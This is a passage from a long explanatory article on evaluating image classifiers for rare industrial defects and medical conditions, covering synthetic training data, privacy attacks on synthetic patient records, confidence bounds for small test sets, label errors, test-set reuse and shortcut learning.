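| 100 | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 500 | 20 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

The improvement is encouraging but amounts to three or four images. The researchers did not train a classifier on the real images alone or on altered copies of them, so the results don't show whether the generated images were needed. They call the test images independent, but the generator learned from 30 interrupted prints and the classifiers from only 15, and the paper does not state whether the test included any of the other 15.

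The Bayesian classifier is meant to flag images that it may misclassify. An ordinary network uses fixed internal numbers, but this one draws those in its last layers at random from learned ranges each time it runs, so repeated runs on one image can give different answers. If the answers differ widely, the image is probably unlike the training data, and the system would send the shaver to a person.

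The researchers have not yet tested sending uncertain parts to a person. This works only if the classifier's uncertainty is reliable, and their results suggest it may not be. With 500 images per type, the classifier got four of the 24 test images wrong, although its repeated predictions hardly differed on average. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 25 percentage points, compared with 9 points with 100 images per type, though a test on 24 images measures this gap only roughly.

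The person would also never see some of the defects. An anomaly detector trained on 50 good shavers inspects each shaver first. It accepts any shaver that scores below a threshold, so a defect it misses never reaches the Bayesian classifier.

### What a fair comparison requires

The standard test is to train a model on synthetic images and test it on real ones, which *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) calls "train-on-synthetic-test-on-real". Developers have to set the real test images apart before training the generator, keep all images of one patient or part on the same side of the split, and avoid using the test images to choose between versions of the model. The comparison also needs a baseline model trained on the same real images as the generator, with ordinary augmentation such as flipping, because this is much easier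 than training a generator.

Zhang and colleagues had 362 photographs of 211 actors and dummies with simulated injuries, taken for a robot system that assesses casualties after a disaster. They held back about 30% of the subjects for testing and used different methods to enlarge the training set to 2,000 images per class. The baseline method was AugMix, which blends several random alterations of the same image.

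None of seven generators consistently beat AugMix across five types of injury. OpenAI's image model did best on severe bleeding, with an average recall of 82.5% over the two classes. On torso injuries it got 47.0%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The results were similar on photographs of welds. Starting from 500 real images per class, AugMix reached 80.5%, and five generators reached 75.4% to 77.8%.

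To find out why, the researchers took classifiers trained on altered real photographs and tested them on about 50 of the best images from each of several generators. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on the generated images than on matching real ones. The generated wounds were clean and typical, so they mostly added cases the classifiers could already handle.

Hand-picking the synthetic images helped somewhat. The researchers mixed the selected images with real ones and applied AugMix to both. When the synthetic images came from a method that lightly reworks real photographs, this combination beat AugMix alone on four injuries but did worse on the fifth. The researchers used standard settings for each generator and acknowledge that better tuning or newer models could change the results.

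### Rare conditions and under-represented groups

Results in medicine are more favourable. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) compared generated images with ordinary augmentation. At a setting that wrongly flags 20% of patients without a lesion, generated images raised sensitivity from 90.0% to 98.8%, cutting the share of missed cases from 10% to about 1%. This would be a large benefit if it held up in use. But at a prevalence of one case in 10,000 patients, the same setting would produce about 2,000 false alarms for each real case.

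*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) used artificial chest X-rays that were balanced by sex, age and ethnic origin. Compared with training on real X-rays alone, training on artificial ones alone raised the average AUC across five test collections by 2.1%, training on a mixture raised it by 2.7%, and training on artificial X-rays first and then on real ones raised it by 6.5%. But the last method beat a mixture of all the available data only when developers had at least 30,000 real X-rays for the second stage, far more than a project on a rare disease would have.

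Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, also proposed using generated images to add examples from patient groups with few real ones. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports that the AUC differed between racial groups by about 0.014 after training on generated X-rays, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 after training on real collections. The gap can also shrink because results get worse for the group that had the best results, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean fewer missed diagnoses.

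*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) counts how often a classifier reports no finding on an X-ray that shows disease. CompDiff's images led to fewer such errors than those of two other generators. *FairGen* (2026) reports large gains in fairness over another generator on skin photographs, X-rays and brain scans. These comparisons help a developer choose a generator, but they don't establish whether generated images are better than ordinary augmentation of real ones.

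Other experiments found little or no benefit. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) tested a new way of selecting generated images. The method raised a score that gives extra weight to misses by only about 0.015 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on one network, with no similar gain on another. The paper advises developers to measure the effect on each rare diagnosis separately, using real images.

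In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic faces of patients with ten rare genetic disorders. With these images, a network's internal representation separated the disorders better, especially those with few real photographs, but recognition did not consistently improve. They also used the same 558 photographs to choose the best version of each model and to report its performance, which tends to inflate results.

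### Are synthetic patients private?

A hospital might hope to publish synthetic records freely because none describes a real patient. In *Synthetic Data* (2020), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso tested whether this is safe by using membership inference, the attack described earlier, on generators trained on 1,000 records. They measured privacy gain, which is 1 if the synthetic data don't help the attacker and 0 if the attacker is always right.

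For randomly chosen people, the gain was close to 1. In a set of Texas hospital records, it averaged below 0.8 for four of five unusual patients, such as those with very high bills or severe illness. With one generator, the gain for one of these patients was below 0.005, so the attacker was right more than 99% of the time.

Small medical datasets often use simpler methods that combine similar patients. One of them, SMOTE, creates a new record x from a real patient a and a similar patient b, using a random number λ between 0 and 1:

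x = a + λ(b − a)

If the first patient is 60 years old with a 20 mm tumour, the second is 70 with a 30 mm tumour, and λ is 0.3, the synthetic patient is 63 with a 23 mm tumour. Every record made from these two patients lies on a straight line between them. Records made from the first patient and a third lie on another line, and the two lines cross at the first patient's real record.

Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, extended this attack to Avatar, a commercial method that several hospitals use. They correctly reconstructed 122 of 449 records in a breast cancer dataset from synthetic data alone, and 80% of the records they proposed were right. They used a setting that researchers had already chosen for two public releases of multiple sclerosis data. The attack recovered only 10 of 2,139 records of people with HIV, and fewer than 5% of the records it proposed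 were right.

They also tried to link each synthetic record to the patient it came from. On those two datasets, they correctly linked about half of SMOTE's records, 10% to 29% of Avatar's and 3% to 5% of those from a third method, Simulant. Guessing would be correct less than 0.3% of the time. This attack requires the original data, so it is a benchmark rather than a realistic threat.

Avatar's developers had described their method as having "no risk of reidentification" and checked it by measuring distances between real and synthetic records. Lautraite and colleagues reconstructed a quarter of the breast cancer records in a setting where, by one of these measures, 98% of patients were hidden. One of the companies whose products they studied has since met them to discuss the attacks.

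*PSyGenTAB* (2026) presents a newer generator that strongly resisted membership and linkage attacks on diabetes records, but also reports that more faithful synthetic data can preserve traces of individuals. Such results are hard to generalise. Ward and Wang (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, found that no single attack worked best across generators and datasets, so synthetic data that resist one attack may be vulnerable to another.

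Differential privacy can protect unusual patients by limiting their influence on the output, but this conflicts with the aim of producing more cases like theirs. If a generator trained without a certain patient has a 1% chance of producing a record with that patient's rare combination of symptoms, adding the patient to the training data can raise the chance to at most 2.7% when ε is 1. The generator therefore can't reliably reproduce a condition that only one patient has. Stadler and colleagues found that differentially private generators protected unusual records much better, but the data they produced were significantly less useful. The original versions of two such generators also leaked information because they took each variable's range from the data, so one patient with an extreme value could visibly widen it.

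### Can synthetic cases count as safety evidence?

Synthetic cases are most useful for testing conditions that developers already know about. An engineer can use a simulator to shrink a pore in a casting, keeping everything else the same, until the model stops detecting it. The FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* lists a similar tool, M-SYNTH, which the US medical device regulator built to compare mammography systems across breast types, radiation doses and tumour visibility. When a model fails on a synthetic case, engineers know what to check on a real part, but a success is weaker evidence because the synthetic case may be easier than a real one, as the generated wounds were.

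Estimating a real failure rate is harder. A model's overall miss rate is

M = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p_K·m_K

where p₁ is the share of real defects that are of the first kind, m₁ is the miss rate for that kind, and K is the number of kinds. Realistic synthetic images can help to estimate the miss rates, but the shares have to come from real production. Suppose a model misses 2% of deep cracks and 40% of faint ones. A synthetic test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 21%. The real rate is about 6% if a tenth of cracks are faint, and 29% if 70% are. A kind of defect that nobody has thought of is missing from the formula altogether.

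Making more synthetic images does not correct for differences between synthetic and real cracks. If a model misses 100 of 10,000 synthetic cracks, its estimated miss rate is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. That margin reflects only the random choice of synthetic images, so the miss rate on real cracks could fall outside it. Developers can estimate the difference in miss rates by testing the model on real and synthetic images of the same kind of crack, but only for kinds with enough real examples. If the same generator also made the training images, the model may have learned the generator's peculiarities and do better on the test than it would on real parts.

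Regulators accept synthetic data as supporting evidence. Allyn reports that Aldo Badano, who directs the FDA division for diagnostic imaging, emphasised the growing importance of synthetic data for evaluating AI and argued that patient images alone will never be enough. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (2025), by Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, presents the conclusions of a working group convened by the UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, and the PHG Foundation. The conclusions are not official guidance and mainly concern records in tables, not images.

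The group supports using synthetic data to test rare, high-risk situations, but says that in most cases regulatory evidence "should not be based purely on synthetic data". Developers should generally rely on such data less for riskier devices, and may have to collect more evidence after a device goes on sale. The group puts faithfulness to the real data ahead of differential privacy and recommends protecting patients by restricting access instead. This would keep unusual cases in the data, but a hospital could not publish the data freely.

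In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA asks developers to explain how they generated any synthetic data and why the data suit their purpose. It also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. Synthetic test images from a generator trained only on the developer's own scans can't meet that recommendation, because they derive from the same sites.

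## How much can a small test set prove?

The foundry eventually has to test its model on real cracks, because tests on synthetic ones can't establish how many real cracks it misses. Suppose it collects 50 defective castings and the model catches them all. The measured miss rate is zero, but a model that misses 2% of defects on average would also catch all 50 about 36% of the time. Statisticians therefore calculate a confidence bound, the highest miss rate that still fits the result reasonably well.

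### When the model misses nothing

If the true miss rate is m and the defects are independent of each other, the model catches all n of them with probability (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate that brings this probability down to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the approximation 3/n to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

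| Defects tested, all caught | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Parts to inspect at one defect in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 500,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million |

The last column applies if the foundry finds its defects by random sampling. At 10,000 castings a day, it would take 300 days to produce three million castings, and somebody would have to check each one with a method that misses no defects. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would need 41 years to see 300 cases of an equally rare condition.

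### When it misses a few

If a model misses two defects out of 100, the best estimate of its miss rate is 2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.24% to 7.0%. A model with a true miss rate of 7.0% would miss two or fewer defects out of 100 only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 0.24% would miss two or more only 2.5% of the time. The test result is therefore consistent with a model that misses about one defect in 400 or about one in 14.

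In the BMW experiment on cast impellers, improving the training data reduced the number of defective castings the model missed from 20 to 7 out of 72. That drop is too large to attribute to chance. But 72 castings are too few to estimate the final model's miss rate precisely, since its confidence interval runs from 4% to 19%.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The number of cases limits a study even when the number of people is large. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly divided 105,934 Swedish women into two groups. In one group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening did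 not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% lower with AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, which implies about 82 and 93 interval cancers. These counts differ by 11, while chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about 13, the square root of their total. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% fall in the interval cancer rate.

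Gommers and colleagues designed their trial to answer an easier question, whether AI support raises the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just under that threshold, so they could conclude that it does not.

Sensitivity did differ significantly, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both cases. By these figures, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers, since interval cancers fell by only 11. Finding a tumour early may help the patient, but some of these tumours might not have caused symptoms for years, if ever.

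### When the reference labels are wrong

A test compares the model's answers with a reference standard, the judgement or measurement that developers treat as the truth. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is wrong on a share e of images, and the reference is independently wrong on a share f. They then disagree on a share

e(1 − f) + f(1 − e)

If the model is wrong 2% of the time and the labels 5% of the time, the measured error rate is 1.9% + 4.9% = 6.8%, more than three times the model's real error rate. A perfect model would appear to be wrong 5% of the time. Halving the real error rate from 2% to 1% would lower the measured rate only from 6.8% to 5.9%, and a small test could easily fail to detect that difference.

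A team that knows f can solve the equation for e, but the answer depends heavily on f. A measured error rate of 6.8% means that the model is wrong on 3.0% of images if 4% of the labels are wrong, but on only 0.9% if 6% are. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, lists seven corrections for a reference whose sensitivity and specificity are known. Developers who don't know those values can try a range. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a test of software that reads head scans, repeated the correction 50,000 times with values drawn at random around a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 98%.

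The equation also assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to those in the reference labels. A model that copied all the inspectors' mistakes and made no others would score 100% while being wrong on 5% of images.

For rare conditions, even very good reference labels can be too inaccurate to test a model. Among a million X-rays with 100 real cases, labels that wrongly mark 0.1% of healthy patients as having the condition add about 1,000 false cases. A perfect model would appear to miss 91% of the labelled cases.

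### Measured error rates in well-known test sets

Developers often assume that test labels are right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this in ten widely used datasets and found an average error rate of at least 3.3%. These are six of them:

| Test set | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.15% |
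| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 2.9% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 5.9% |
| QuickDraw, sketches | 10.1% |

The true error rates are probably higher, because people reviewed only the labels that confident learning had flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had people re-annotate all 50,000 ImageNet test images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice as many as the review of flagged labels had found. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, so a single label could not describe them fully.

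New labels can also be wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that two complete human relabellings of ImageNet agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label was right.

Automatic checks for label errors work badly when annotators repeat the same mistake. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a review of scanned documents that took seven people about two years. They found that 11.8% of test pages were mislabelled or too unclear to label with confidence. Confident learning, an automatic check, had estimated an error rate of only 2% to 6% because the model had learned the annotators' mistakes.

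Chest X-ray labels can be much less reliable. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from each of two large public collections and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. For pneumothorax, they agreed with 20% to 40%. The sample had 20 images for each of six labels, so it overrepresents difficult diagnoses, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Even so, a hospital can learn very little from a miss rate measured against such labels.

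Wrong labels can also make developers choose the wrong model. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced labelling errors more than smaller ones, and so scored too well on the mislabelled images. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* compares how models rank when judged against radiologists' readings of the images and against labels from the written reports. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the two rankings of fine-tuned vision-language models were only weakly correlated (about 0.21).

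A team that builds a "difficult" test set from its models' failures may end up with mostly mislabelled images. Guo looked at 1,892 ImageNet photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images.

Measuring the label error rate takes many checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports that two methods needed about 1,400 and 1,540 checks to measure an error rate of 8% to within two percentage points. These methods let auditors look at the result after every check and stop once the estimate is precise enough. A sample with a size fixed in advance would need about 750 checks. A factory with only 300 test images should have experts recheck them all.

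### Many defect types and groups of patients

An upper limit of 1% on the overall miss rate does not apply to each type of defect. If the 300 defects fall into five equally common types, each type has 60 examples, and catching all 60 gives an upper limit of 4.9% for that type. A type that makes up 2% of defects has only six examples, so its limit is 39% even if the model catches all six.

Calculating more limits also raises the chance that at least one is too low. With five separate 95% limits, that chance is up to 23%. Using 99% limits reduces it to about 5% but raises the limit for each of the five types to 7.4%.

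Medical test sets become small just as quickly when divided by finding. The 650 X-rays in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* were chosen to include many abnormal ones, yet only four of 12 findings had at least 50 positive cases under either reference.

Groups of patients can differ too much for an average to be useful. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports that a network's specificity on PadChest, the Spanish collection, was 70% for patients aged 40 to 64 but 29% for those under 40, who made up 6.3% of the data. A test set of 300 cases with the same age mix would have about 19 cases from patients under 40. Even if the model caught all of them, the upper limit on that group's miss rate would be about 15%.

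### Several images of the same patient or batch

The 3/n rule counts independent cases. If 300 images come from 75 patients with four images each, a model that recognises a patient's disease in one image will probably recognise it in the others. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of images per patient and ρ measures how closely results for the same patient agree. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. With ρ at 0.6, the 300 images are worth about 107 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1.0% to 2.8%. With ρ at 1, they are worth 75, and the limit is 3.9%.

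In a factory, the effective sample size can shrink even more. If 300 porous castings all come from three bad batches of metal, the test may contain little more than three independent cases. With three cases, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 63%, even if the model catches every defect. A test with no misses also can't be used to estimate ρ, the correlation between results from the same patient or batch, so the cautious choice is to count patients or batches instead of images.

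Repeated images do more harm when they are split between the training and test sets, as in the gearbox study. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, warn of the same problem when data from one patient appear in both sets. In the scanned documents described above, some sheets appear in both sets because people scanned them more than once.

### How the data-centric loop uses up a test set

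If developers study the model's errors on the test set, each round of the data-centric loop transfers information from the test set to the training set. A team might rewrite a labelling rule after seeing which scratched pills the model failed on, or collect more images that resemble those pills. The next test score then partly measures how well the team fixed the errors on those particular pills.

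Choosing the best of many versions also inflates the score. Suppose a team trains a model on each of 20 versions of its data and tests them all on the same 100 defects, and each model has a true miss rate of 10%. If their results are independent, the best model will on average appear to miss about 5%. Models trained on successive versions usually make similar mistakes, so the real bias would be smaller.

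Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that even a large test set can mislead if it is also used to build the model. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then selected measurements that were correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the test set.

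Scores vary more on small test sets. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical imaging competitions. In five of them, the typical difference between a model's scores on two test sets was larger than the gap between the winner and the top 10% of entries. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* describes a contest with a public test set of 198 patients. One participant worked out every patient's label from the published scores, and several others copied the method and got perfect results.

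The usual protection is to keep two sets outside training, a development set for error analysis and a sealed test set for the final measurement. The foundry finds one defect a day, so a second set of 50 defects takes 50 days to collect, and a small team will be tempted to do without it.

A team that has to use the sealed set several times can limit what it learns each time. If it learns only whether each version passed, never which castings failed, and stops at the first pass, it can allow for up to 20 attempts by replacing 3/n with about 6/n. Detecting all 300 defects would then support an upper limit of 2% on the miss rate, instead of 1%. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops more efficient methods on the same principle for small medical test sets.

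Dwork and colleagues propose that a team access its test set only through a program. If a model's training and test scores are close, the program just confirms that they are. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added. This worked in their experiment with 10,000 test examples, but the noise would be a serious problem with 72 defective castings.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

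As with active label cleaning, a team biases the result if it rechecks only the labels that the tested model contradicts. Suppose 100 test castings are labelled "defective" and the model passes 10 of them. Experts recheck those 10 and remove four that turn out to be sound. The measured miss rate falls from 10% to 6.3%. Nobody rechecks the other 90, or the castings that both the inspector and the model passed, so the procedure can raise the model's score but never lower it.

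Medical statisticians use the term discrepant resolution for investigating only the results that disagree with the reference and then recalculating the test's performance. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the method's problems, yet developers still use it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated only the 62 results that disagreed with the reference, and the recalculation raised the test's agreement on positive samples to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* takes the safer approach of reporting what an investigation of the disagreements found without recalculating the test's performance.

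A team that can't recheck everything can recheck a random sample of the agreements as well, and scale up the number of errors it finds there to estimate the total among all the agreements.

### Planning the number of cases

Developers should decide how many defects they need before they start testing. A test that allows no misses needs the fewest, but good models often fail it. The table shows three ways to demonstrate a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence:

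| Misses allowed | Defects needed | Chance of passing, true miss rate 0.5% | Chance of passing, true miss rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A model that misses 0.5% of defects meets the requirement comfortably but fails the smallest test nearly four times out of five. The foundry can either improve the model until it is far better than required or collect twice as many defects. It must choose the number of allowed misses in advance, because adding defects after each failure would give the model extra chances to pass.

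Some developers plan for the width of the interval instead. *Multicenter evaluation of the Idylla IDH1-2 Mutation Assay Kit*, a study of a genetic test for brain tumours, calculated the interval for 50 to 300 samples, half of them positive, with an expected sensitivity of 95%. With 50 samples the interval runs from about 79% to 99%, and with 300 it runs from about 90% to 97%. Such plans depend on guessing the sensitivity correctly.

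### Enriched test sets

A team can avoid inspecting three million castings by building a test set from good castings and defective ones it already has. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) describes a medical example. A language model read the reports of 13,735 X-ray examinations, and an algorithm then selected 1,000 examinations, each with at least one of 12 common findings.

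Enrichment makes the share of correct alarms look much too high, so the team has to recalculate it for the real prevalence:

share of alarms that are real = sπ / (sπ + a(1 − π))

Here s is the sensitivity, a is the share of good parts that the model rejects, and π is the prevalence of defects. If s is 98% and a is 1%, 99% of alarms are real when half the parts in the test set are defective, but fewer than 1% are real when only one part in 10,000 is defective.

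The correction assumes that the selected defects are as hard to find as those in production. If inspectors overlook 30% of defects, the foundry's collection contains only the other 70%. If the model then misses 2% of the defects that inspectors find and half of those they overlook, the enriched test gives a miss rate of 2%, but the true rate is 16%. The selection of X-rays could have a similar weakness, because a finding that the radiologist overlooked is unlikely to be in the report.

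### Pooling results from several sites

If 50 hospitals pool their results, the wait for 300 cases falls from 41 years to 300 days. But the pooled miss rate is an average. If four hospitals each have a miss rate of 1% and a fifth has 20%, the average over equal numbers of cases is 4.8%, which does not match the rate at any of them.

*Machine Learning Automation Toolbox (MLaut)* (2019) points out that the number of hospitals in a test matters more than the number of patients for predicting how a model will perform at a hospital that took no part. The formula for defects also applies to hospitals. If a model performs acceptably at all ten hospitals that test it, the 95% upper limit on the share of hospitals where it would perform unacceptably is 26%. With 50 hospitals, the limit is 5.8%. These limits assume that the hospitals are a random sample, but those that volunteer probably have better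 equipment and more staff than most.

### Using earlier evidence

The 3/n rule doesn't use anything the foundry knew before the test. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge, called a prior, with the new results. For a miss rate, a prior can work like an imaginary earlier test with its own misses and catches. A common neutral choice is one miss and one catch. After 50 real catches, the total is one miss and 51 catches, which gives a 95% upper limit of 5.7%, almost the same as without the prior.

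Now suppose the model's previous version missed two of 200 defects. Adding these results to the neutral prior gives three misses and 199 catches, and the 50 new catches bring the total to three misses and 249 catches. The upper limit on the miss rate falls to 2.5%. With a new test alone, the model would need to catch about 120 defects without a miss to reach the same limit.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that informative priors are especially valuable when a test has found no failures, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". One reason it gives is that supposedly neutral priors can give different results. After 50 catches and no misses, the prior above gives an expected miss rate of 1.9%, while another popular choice, equivalent to having already seen half a miss and half a catch, gives 1.0%.

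*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when people combine several risks. If 300 defects are split equally among ten types and the model catches them all, the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5% for each type. Averaging those limits gives 9.5% overall, although the 300 defects together support a limit of 1.0%.

A strong prior is dangerous if the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose a change to the training data raised the true miss rate to 10%, and the new version misses five of the 50 defects. Combining this with the earlier results gives an expected miss rate of 3.2% and an upper limit of 5.2%, so the true rate is well above the range the foundry considers plausible. With so few new cases, the prior largely determines the estimate. The prior also usually comes from tests run by the developer, who has an interest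 in a good result.

One compromise is to count each of the 200 earlier results as half a case. Combined with the 50 new catches, this gives an upper limit of 3.1% on the miss rate, compared with 5.7% with no earlier evidence and 2.5% with full weight. The foundry can report all three limits. If its customer requires a miss rate below 4%, the decision depends on how similar the two versions are, and testing 50 defects can't establish that.

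## Why do models that passed their tests fail in use?

A foundry can test its model on thousands of correctly labelled castings and still get a misleading result if every picture comes from the same production line, lamp and camera. The best-known failures of this kind come from hospitals and date from 2018 to 2021, but newer models have many of the same weaknesses.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

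A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that merely accompanies the disease in its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested it on other patients from both institutions and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana.

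| Test images | AUC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The labels recorded pneumonia in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so roughly nine in ten pneumonia cases in the joint test came from Mount Sinai. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked Mount Sinai's images above the NIH's scored 0.861. Recognising the hospital was easy, since another network did it correctly for more than 99.9% of images from these two sources. That network relied partly on the metal markers that technicians use to show left and right.

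The AUC of 0.931 overstated the model's skill. The model did about as well in Indiana as it did among Mount Sinai's own patients, so the fall to 0.815 does not show that it lost skill at a new hospital. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital was enough to reveal this.

Inconsistent labelling probably created part of the shortcut. Mount Sinai's software counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so the two hospitals in effect used different cut-offs. Mount Sinai also had sicker patients, many of them too unstable to leave the ward for an X-ray.

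To test their explanation, Zech and colleagues trained new models on 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise.

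Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41% against 33%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the images.

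More recent studies have found similar effects in pathology foundation models, which are large pretrained networks for microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain tissue differently, so an image can reveal where it came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) took 2,000 image patches and found the 50 that each model represented as most similar to each patch. They divided the number of these neighbours with the same type of cancer by the number from the same medical centre. Only one of ten models had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. When a simple classifier using another model, Phikon-v2, predicted the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre, compared with 20% expected by chance.

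*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later evaluation of 20 such models. None was fully robust, but models trained on more data tended to do better. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) found that the information about the centre also affects predictions for whole slides, and that a standard statistical correction did not help consistently. Further training can reduce the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports higher robustness scores for every model tested, with little loss in the ability to tell tissue types apart.

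*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model may contain information that identifies the hospital without using it for diagnosis. In one experiment it describes, researchers removed most of this information from a model's output. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Removing this information can also do harm, because the hospital may indicate how severe a patient's illness is.

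### Missing the untreated patients

A good average can hide bad results for the patients who most need a diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detected pneumothorax in the NIH X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the trapped air out. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain, and the AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one.

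An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but patients with a drain are already being treated. They made up 80% of the test cases, so the average mostly reflected cases that were easier and less useful to detect. The figure for patients without a drain, 0.77, is more relevant to an emergency department, where most patients arrive without one. The published numbers don't fit together perfectly, since 0.94 and 0.77 would average about 0.91 if both groups were compared with the same healthy patients. But the gap between the groups is much larger than this discrepancy.

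A model that hasn't learned a shortcut can still fail in use on rare or faint forms of a disease. A network for detecting hip fractures caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that the radiologist classed as subtle and 91.1% of the 81 in another uncommon group.

Developers can label the subgroups they already know about, or look for patterns in the errors as the radiologist did. They can also have a program group images that the model represents similarly, then compare the groups' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested this method on the pneumothorax cases. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the group with few errors and 17% of those in the group with many, so the method had roughly separated the cases with drains from those without. It worked much less well on a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

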